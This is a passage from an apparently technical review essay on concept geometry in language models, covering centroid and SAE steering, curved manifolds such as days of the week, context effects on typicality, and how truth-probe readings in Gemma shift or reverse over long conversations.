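Neither the vector nor the operation alone explains the gain. SAE features did better than centroids when the vector was added to the activation, but centroids did better when the activation was moved towards the vector. The choice of operation clearly matters for centroids. For SAE features, the difference of 0.018 between operations could be chance, because scores varied by about 0.2 between features. An SAE feature also has no natural length, so the point "halfway to the feature" depends on the length chosen for it.

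Shafran and colleagues infer that a centroid encodes an absolute position, which is why adding it works badly. The two operations are more alike than this suggests. For any positive t,

x + t·m = (1 + t)·[(1 − a)x + a·m], with a = t/(1 + t).

Adding a whole centroid to an activation, for example, gives a vector in the same direction as the midpoint between them, but twice as long. Gemma and Llama rescale an activation before a layer reads it, so the next layer receives almost the same input whether the activation is moved to the midpoint or has the whole centroid added. But each layer then adds its output to the unscaled activation, and the same addition changes a long activation less than a short one. The drop from 0.24 to 0.124 may therefore show only that steering works better when activations keep a normal length.

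A fairer test of location against direction would add t(m − c), where c is the average of all activations. This keeps the direction from the average towards the region and leaves out what all activations have in common. It would also help to go past the centroid, because up to that point steering should succeed whether the concept is represented by a prototype, a boundary or an axis. The strengths for centroid steering ranged from a = 0.15 to a = 0.8, so the activations never reached the centroid.

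### Concepts that lie along a curve

Some concepts have a shape that neither a single direction nor a single centre can describe. The standard example is the days of the week, whose activations form a rough circle in Llama 3.1 8B. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked the model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the layer 28 activations for each correct answer to get a centroid for each day. To test what happens between these centroids, they moved activations from one to another, either in a straight line or along a smooth curve through the centroids of the days in between.

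Along the curve, the model's answer changed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday and so on, while along the straight line it jumped between days that aren't consecutive. Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated words together had a higher probability than any single day. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary by Goodfire, where much of the team works, describes the same effect.

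The geometry of a circle explains why. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of a straight line between two days k steps apart is cos(180°·k/7) from the centre. This distance is 0.90 for neighbouring days, so the line stays close to the circle. For days three steps apart it is 0.22, so the line passes through the nearly empty middle.

This is the blending test for convexity applied to the category "day of the week", and the category fails it. The category's centroid is in the middle of the circle, where the model may not name any day, so the centroid isn't a prototype either. But each day does have a usable centroid, and its region may well be convex, so a single location may describe Monday even if it doesn't describe days of the week in general.

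The same happened with months, letters and ages. The table gives the total departure of the model's outputs from the ones it produces naturally, where lower is better:

| Concept | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The curve is bound to do better to some extent, because it passes through or near the centroids of the intermediate values, and an activation at Tuesday's centroid should make the model answer "Tuesday". Wurgaft and colleagues therefore also worked backwards, choosing a natural sequence of outputs and searching for activations that would produce it, without using the curve in the search. The paths they found resembled the curve much more than a straight path did. For days, the share of variation that matched the curve was 0.77 for the paths they found and 0.42 for the straight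 path. For ages, the figures were 0.47 and 0.24. They limited the search to 32 dimensions derived from the same activations, which made a match somewhat easier.

The method also worked for a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. Halfway along a straight path between two positions, the predicted car was blurred or in an ambiguous place, but along the curve it drove up the hill. In all these cases, the researchers knew the order of the values beforehand, and the output named or showed the value directly. Wurgaft and colleagues say that concepts without such an order, such as a tendency to flatter the user, have yet to be tested.

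Curved concepts also make SAE features harder to interpret. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways an SAE can represent such a concept. A small group of features can span the whole space that contains the curve, as two perpendicular directions span the plane of a circle, in which case no single feature stands for a particular value of the concept. Alternatively, many features can each cover a short stretch of the curve, so that each stands for a particular value. Trained SAEs mixed the two.

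Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* illustrates this with temperature in Llama 3.1 8B. A feature labelled as cold weather is active at one end of the curve, a feature labelled as extreme heat is active at the other, and more features cover other parts. Someone who found only the cold-weather feature could easily mistake it for a complete concept with its own direction, when it covers only part of the temperature scale. The feature would respond more strongly to some kinds of cold than to others, much like a category with typical members. To find the whole scale, Goodfire grouped features by how their activity depends on one another and examined the space that each group spans.

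## Experiments that change the context

The centroids in the last section came from activations pooled over many contexts. Pooling makes sense if a concept stays in roughly the same place from one sentence to the next, but for people, typicality changes with context. In 1983 Emilie Roth and Edward Shoben timed people as they read "Mary was very fond of ducks". Medin and Shoben (1988), in *Context and Structure in Conceptual Combination*, report that people read it fastest after a sentence in which Mary saw a bird swimming, slower after a neutral sentence in which she watched a bird all day, and slowest after one in which the bird was on a telephone wire. Birds that people ordinarily rate as typical had an advantage only after the neutral sentence.

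Roth (1980), in *Context Effects on the Representation of Meaning*, tested and rejected the idea that context makes a category word stand for one example. On that view, "bird" in a sentence about water would mean a duck, and other birds would be typical if they resembled ducks. People rated how well items fitted a category word in a sentence. Their ratings were graded, as they are without a context, but similarity to the item that the sentence most strongly suggested could not explain the other ratings. In another experiment, people decided whether an item could be the thing the sentence mentioned, and the item's ordinary typicality had no effect on their speed.

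Barsalou argued that graded structure is unstable in general. Medin and Shoben describe a study by Barsalou and Sewell in which American students rated typicality from the point of view of, for example, a French person, a business person or a hippie. Students agreed with others who took the same point of view, but agreed little with those who took a different one. Barsalou also found that even categories people make up on the spot to serve a goal, such as things to save from a burning house, have good and poor examples, although hardly anyone can have stored a prototype for them beforehand.

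### A stable core with changing weights

Dieciuc and Folstein (2018), in *Typicality*, reply that typicality can be both stable and unstable. The stable kind, which they call structural typicality, reflects which features go together in long-term memory. The unstable kind, functional typicality, depends on which part of that knowledge a task requires. As evidence for the stable kind, they cite a study in which taking another person's perspective changed people's judgments of ideals but not of typicality, a finding that conflicts with Barsalou and Sewell's result. They also cite patients with semantic dementia, a disease that destroys knowledge of meanings. These patients may deny that a penguin is a bird and say that a butterfly is one, even though nothing in the task favours one kind of bird.

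Gärdenfors's theory allows for the same combination. The dimensions of a conceptual space stay the same, and the context determines how much each one counts towards the distance from a prototype p:

d(x, p)² = c₁(x₁ − p₁)² + c₂(x₂ − p₂)² + …

A large weight on price, for instance, would bring the Ferrari of the earlier example closer to the diamond.

Changing the weights alone can't always explain how a duck becomes a better example of a bird than a robin, though. If the robin is closer to the bird prototype on every dimension, it is closer overall whatever the weights, so the prototype has to move for the duck to become the better example.

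Medin and Shoben tested Smith and Osherson's modification model, which includes both changes. In Medin and Shoben's description, adding "red" to "apple" moves the prototype's colour to red and doubles the weight of colour, but leaves shape and texture unchanged. They found that an adjective can also affect features it doesn't name. People judged small spoons more typical than large ones, but judged large wooden spoons more typical than small wooden ones, so naming the material had also moved the prototype's size. People also considered white and grey more similar than grey and black for hair, but less similar for clouds. On a single scale of brightness, a new weight multiplies both differences by the same number and can't reverse their order. People must therefore be using something besides brightness, perhaps age for hair and rain for clouds.

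A stable core could still explain these results, but it would have to contain more than a prototype. Someone who remembers that wooden spoons tend to be large can use that same knowledge to work out a different prototype for each context. Caplan and Barr (1988) point out in *A Comparison of Context Effects for Typicality and Category Membership Ratings* that context effects can also support exemplar accounts, in which a sentence about swimming could make remembered ducks count for more than remembered robins.

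### What context can change in a network

A new context can shift the activations of both members and non-members of a category and change the threshold that best separates them. It can rotate the direction from one group to the other. It can also move particular items across the boundary without changing the boundary. Any of these changes can make a probe trained in the old context fail, but they have different implications for the concept.

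In the earlier example, the two classes have centroids at (2, 0) and (0, 0) and a boundary at x₁ = 1. If a new context adds (1.5, 0) to every activation, the centroids move to (3.5, 0) and (1.5, 0). The difference of means is still (2, 0), so the direction is unchanged, but the centroid of the non-members is now on the members' side of the old boundary. If x₁ has a variance of 1 within each class, the old probe classifies 69% of non-members as members, and its overall accuracy falls from 84% to 65%. Moving the threshold to 2.5 restores the 84%. The probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member stays at 92% throughout, because that comparison doesn't use the threshold.

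A context shift that has nothing to do with the concept can also change a probe's scores. With a covariance of 0.8, the optimal probe for the same two classes was about (5.56, −4.44), where the negative weight on x₂ served to cancel noise. Adding (0, 1.5) to every activation leaves x₁ unchanged, but that negative weight lowers every score by 6.67. The members' centroid originally scored 5.56 above the threshold, so it is now on the wrong side.

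Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found both a shift in probe scores and a change of direction. They trained probes on plain true and false statements, then applied them to statements inside formatting that marks chat turns. At layer 56 of Llama 3.3 70B, a true statement still scored higher than a false one 92% of the time, although the scores as a whole had shifted. At layers 24 to 30, the ranking fell to chance, so adjusting the threshold could not have made the probe work there.

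The general way to test for a stable direction is to train a classifier in one context and test it in another. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) uses this test and describes the geometry that would pass it. If every item moves by about the same vector when the context changes, the directions between items stay the same.

Real contexts seem to move words' activations partly in a common direction and partly in directions that differ from word to word. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, put about 1,000 words into a neutral sentence and five others, which mentioned, for example, the word's category or a typical situation. They measured how far and in which direction each word's activation moved. They stress that no single vector describes these movements, and the first principal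 component accounted for only 7 to 15% of the variance. But principal component analysis normally subtracts the average movement first, so this percentage is weak evidence of how large the common shift is. Their measure of angular spread is more informative, and implies that the movements typically pointed 38 to 50 degrees away from their average direction, whereas unrelated movements would be about 90 degrees away.

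Abstract words also varied more in direction than concrete ones, and words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less, although both correlations were modest. If abstract and concrete words move differently on average, the direction from one group to the other must change with the context.

A rule stated in the prompt can replace the usual arrangement of a category's members with a new one. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) told language models that the days of the week had a new order, such as one in which Monday follows Wednesday. For each day, they averaged the activations at the end of the prompt, then compared the distances between these averages with the distances between the days in the new and usual orders. In Gemma-31B, the rank correlation was 0.87 for the new order and −0.03 for the usual one. Shifting every day's activations by the same amount could not have produced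 this result, because it would have left the distances unchanged. When the rule arranged the same days in a tree, the activations separated by depth in the tree instead of forming a ring.

David and Fomin also checked that the model used the new arrangement. When they replaced one day's activation with another's, the model answered with the day that followed the replacement in the new order. Smaller models did this less cleanly or kept the usual order. Even in Gemma-31B, the activation at the day's own token followed the usual order, and the new order appeared only later in the sentence.

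### Factuality over the course of a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked a concept direction for factuality, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They collected yes/no questions with clear answers, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and balanced them so that "yes" and "no" were equally often correct. They gave the model each question twice, once answered "Yes" and once "No", and recorded the activation at the answer. They then trained a logistic regression to predict from this activation whether the answer was factual. Supplying the answers let them score even those the model would never have chosen.

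To summarise the results, they computed a margin over all the questions q:

margin = Σ [s(q, factual answer) − s(q, non-factual answer)],

where s is the probe's score. The margin is positive if the probe favours the factual answers and negative if it favours the others. The constant b in the score cancels, and so does any vector that the context adds to both answers. The common shift in the worked example therefore can't make the margin negative. A general drift towards "yes" can't either, because it helps the factual answer in half of the questions and hurts it in the other half.

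Lampinen and colleagues first tested a prompt in which the user announced that it was opposite day and asked for reversed answers, followed by two examples of reversed answers. The model's accuracy on general questions fell from 99% to 11.8%. The margin turned negative, meaning that the probe scored the non-factual answers as more factual. A probe for ethics, trained in the same way, also flipped. In the original training examples, the factual answer was always the answer that suited the context, so training did not separate the two properties.

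They therefore trained a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day versions of the questions, labelling both by the real facts. They used this more robust probe for the main experiments.

In those experiments, they replayed long conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. In one, which came from earlier research, the user and the model discuss whether the model is conscious. In another, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same throughout. For questions about the topic of the conversation it became negative, so the probe now scored the factual answers as less factual than the alternatives. The model's own accuracy changed in a similar way:

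| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | |
| Chakras | 77.8% | | 0% |

The chakra questions are a better test than the consciousness questions because nobody knows for certain whether a language model has experiences. Lampinen and colleagues chose the chakra conversation partly for this reason. The probe's scores for both answers to the consciousness questions also drifted towards "non-factual", so there was a common shift as well as a reversal.

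The result was much the same when the researchers kept the user's side of the consciousness conversation but replaced the prewritten replies with Gemma's own. When they gave Gemma a script in which two language models argue about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. When they ended the chakra conversation with an exchange in which Gemma criticised its earlier answers, the margin moved back towards the factual answers, but not far enough for the probe to favour them reliably.

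Stories had a much weaker effect than the conversations did. The margin hardly changed after the user had the model write a story about a civilisation inside the sun, and it changed somewhat more after a story about a language model that becomes conscious. The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one. Qwen3 14B reproduced the opposite-day result, but it answered the subtler questions too poorly for the other tests.

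A long conversation could also reverse the effect of steering, though it didn't always. Lampinen and colleagues trained a separate probe on the token just before the answer and moved activations along its direction. With no conversation, this made "yes" more likely. After the chakra conversation, the same steering made "no" more likely on the chakra questions. After the consciousness conversation, it still made "yes" more likely.

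### Three explanations for the reversals

The network may now represent the claims about chakras as factual, so that the answers crossed a boundary that did not move. Alternatively, the direction that separates factual from non-factual answers may have rotated, so that the old probe no longer measures it. Or the probe may always have measured whether an answer suits the model's current role.

The old probe still sorted the general questions correctly in the same conversations, which is evidence against the whole direction having turned, although it could have turned for some topics. The steering result suggests some change in how the network uses a direction, because a fixed linear score can't explain either that result or the reversals that Braun and colleagues found. But the steering test used a different probe at a different token, so it can't show whether the factuality direction had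 turned.

The argument between the two models fits the role explanation best. We would not expect a network that had accepted a claim to reverse its position at every turn, but a role changes whenever the speaker does. The weak effect of stories also fits, because someone can write a story without speaking as one of its characters. Lampinen and colleagues also favour role-play over belief as the explanation.

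The opposite-day training rules out only the simplest version of this explanation, that the probe measures whichever answer the model is about to give. On opposite day, the assistant gives wrong answers on purpose and the user knows it, whereas the assistant in the chakra conversation makes its claims sincerely. The probe could therefore measure what the current character accepts as true, which matched the facts in both kinds of training example.

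Suppose, for example, that one coordinate of an activation is 1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and a second measures how far the current character accepts the answer. In training, true answers lie at (1, 1) and false ones at (−1, −1), so a probe learns the direction (1, 1). After the conversation, true answers about chakras lie at (1, −2), because the character rejects them, and false ones lie at (−1, 2). The old probe gives them scores of −1 and 1, so they appear to have swapped sides. But a probe trained on both general and chakra questions in the new context could learn the direction (1, 0) and classify them all correctly. It would also work on the original examples, which would show that the direction of truth had not moved and that the old probe had mixed it with the character's acceptance.

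Lampinen and colleagues did not refit the probe after the conversations. An experiment refitting it would have to include general questions, because chakra questions alone can't separate the explanations: if every answer has swapped sides, reversing the direction and reversing the labels give the same result. It would also need chakra questions held out from the new probe's training, since a probe with thousands of weights can fit almost any labels on a small set.

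If a probe trained on the real facts failed on the unseen chakra questions while one trained on the character's opinions succeeded, that would support a real crossing. If the probe trained on the facts succeeded, factual information would still be present, and we would then test that probe with no conversation. Success there would suggest a mixed probe, as in the example, while failure would suggest that the direction had turned.

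The closest existing experiment recomputes truth vectors in context. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, asked four models to support or refute a statement, with and without a relevant text. For each statement, they subtracted the activation before the false completion from the activation before the true one. The vectors with and without the text were nearly perpendicular in early layers and became more similar in the middle layers. After that, their similarity levelled off or fell. Texts that contradicted what the model had learned in training changed the direction more than texts that agreed with it.

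This result doesn't show that the direction of truth turns, because swapping the labels "true" and "false" for a statement would reverse both of its vectors without changing the angle between them. The angle measures how the text changes the difference between being about to support the statement and being about to refute it. Each vector also comes from a single pair of prompts, so details of the wording will increase the angle. Averaging the vectors over many statements before comparing them would remove much of this noise.

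Refitted probes also need a baseline. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared a small Qwen model before and after further training, which changed its weights rather than its context. Probes fitted to each version to distinguish reasoning problems from factual questions ranked them perfectly, but the cosine between the two probes averaged only 0.445. This suggests that information can survive while its direction changes, although two probes for the same unchanged model might also differ, because 400 examples in 1,024 dimensions can usually be separated in many directions. The differences of means, which are less affected by this problem, had a similar cosine of 0.453.

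Other experiments found that role-play changes truth-probe readings very little. Sturgeon and colleagues instructed Llama 3.3 70B to be a historical figure such as Darwin, and it took on the identity in every test. False claims that the figure would have believed, such as that light travels through an ether, moved slightly towards the true side of the truth probe for all 15 characters, but they stayed close to other false claims. A probe trained to recognise what the characters would believe was almost perpendicular to the truth probe. This is evidence against the idea that truth probes generally measure what suits a role, although random directions in so many dimensions are also nearly perpendicular.

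Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, obtained a similar result without a truth probe. They put false statements in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B and translated its middle-layer activations into words. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared more often in the translations than with an empty prompt, even while the model processed text that treated the statement as true. Asserting a statement in the prompt was apparently not enough to make the model represent it as true.

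The results may be compatible. The instruction to play Darwin and the request for a story both make the pretence explicit, whereas in the chakra conversation the assistant gradually adopts the claims as its own. Model size may also matter, since Lampinen and colleagues saw little change in their smallest model. For now, the most plausible explanation is that the answers cross a fairly stable boundary between what the current speaker accepts and what it rejects. Nobody has yet done the refitting that could show whether a direction for the real facts survives alongside it.

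### Vectors that depend on the format

A vector can be important to a network's behaviour without staying the same across contexts. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied seven relations, such as "antonym" and "cause and effect", in four Llama and Qwen models. Each prompt gave a few examples of a relation and then a new example for the model to complete. The prompts came in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice.

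The researchers built two kinds of vector from the outputs of attention heads. For function vectors, they corrupted the examples in a prompt, replaced one head's output with its output from an intact prompt, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They then added up the outputs of the heads that raised this probability most. For concept vectors, they chose the heads whose outputs were most alike for prompts with the same relation, regardless of format. In every model, the two methods had at most four of their top 20 heads in common.

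Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when extracted from open questions and from multiple-choice questions. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation but retained some information about the format. Their stability partly results from how the researchers chose the attention heads, so the steering experiments are a better test.

In one set of experiments, researchers gave a model prompts that mixed antonyms with French translations, then added either a function vector or a concept vector for "antonym". When the word to complete was "salty", the function vector from English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The function vector from multiple-choice questions instead raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because those answers begin with one. The concept vectors raised the probability of "sweet" by 49 points when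 they came from English questions, 54 from French ones and 35 from multiple-choice ones. But they had little effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation, so they seem to be able to strengthen a task that is already present but not start one.

Opiełka and colleagues conclude that a function vector depends on both the relation and the format, but the direction that separates antonyms from other relations may still be the same in each format. Suppose the average activation for antonyms is (5, 0, 1) for open questions and (0, 5, 1) for multiple choice. The cosine between them is only 0.04. If the averages for synonyms are (5, 0, −1) and (0, 5, −1), the difference between antonyms and synonyms is (0, 0, 2) in both formats. The format has shifted both relations by the same amount, as in the worked example of a common shift. The multiple-choice vector would still produce brackets,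 because adding it also adds the 5 for the format. Subtracting the average vector for each format before comparing relations would show how much of the difference between formats comes from this shift.

Some relations may have no stable vector at all. In an earlier study, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) looked for vectors for "previous" and "next" in two Llama models. The activations clustered by familiar list, such as the alphabet or the days of the week, or by whether the prompt used words or letters. Their concept-vector method found no shared representation of "next" across these cases.

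### One prototype, several prototypes or a region for each context

Words whose meaning depends on context have long been a problem for word vectors. A single vector for "bishop" has to cover both the chess piece and the clergyman, and the average of the two may not be close to either. In 2020 Gabriella Chronis and Katrin Erk clustered BERT's activations for many occurrences of each word and used the centre of each cluster as a prototype. One prototype for "bishop" could be near "rook" and another near "rabbi". Using several prototypes per word better predicted how similar or related people judge words to be. Chronis and Erk also found these prototypes less sensitive to unusual occurrences than a model that stores every example. Renner and colleagues later used similar clusters to predict typicality, and the Gaussian regions of Shafran and colleagues extend the idea from single words to all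 activations.

More prototypes always fit the existing data at least as well, and with one for each occurrence the model becomes an exemplar memory. The number therefore has to depend on how well the prototypes describe new contexts. The simplest candidate is a single prototype m with a shift s that is the same for every concept in a context:

x = m + s + noise

One can test this by subtracting each context's average activation from the activations and checking whether those for the concept then cluster around one point. If they do, one prototype is enough for all the contexts, although the threshold for membership has to move with the shift. The relations that Opiełka and colleagues studied might fit this pattern.

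If separate clusters remain after the subtraction, and new contexts keep falling into the same few clusters, several prototypes describe the concept better. "Bishop" is a clear case because its two meanings share little and almost any sentence uses only one of them. Human judgments about birds are harder to describe with a few prototypes, such as a duck and a robin. Roth found that each context produced its own graded structure, which a single suggested example could not account for.

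No short list of prototypes could cover the weekdays in David and Fomin's experiment, since seven days have 5,040 possible orders and a prompt can impose any of them. A model of such data needs a rule that takes the context as input and returns the positions or the boundary. For a linear boundary, the category in context c is the set of points where

w(c)·x + b(c) > 0.

If w and b can take any values in each context, this description can fit almost anything and predicts nothing about the next context. It becomes useful when the rule correctly predicts the boundary in contexts that weren't used to fit it.

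Whether a single fixed region can describe the answers about chakras depends on what the direction is supposed to represent. If it represents what the current speaker accepts, a fixed region may fit the data, and the conversation only changes which answers fall inside it. If it represents what is true, the boundary would have to depend on the conversation, because the answers' activations changed sides while the facts about chakras stayed the same.
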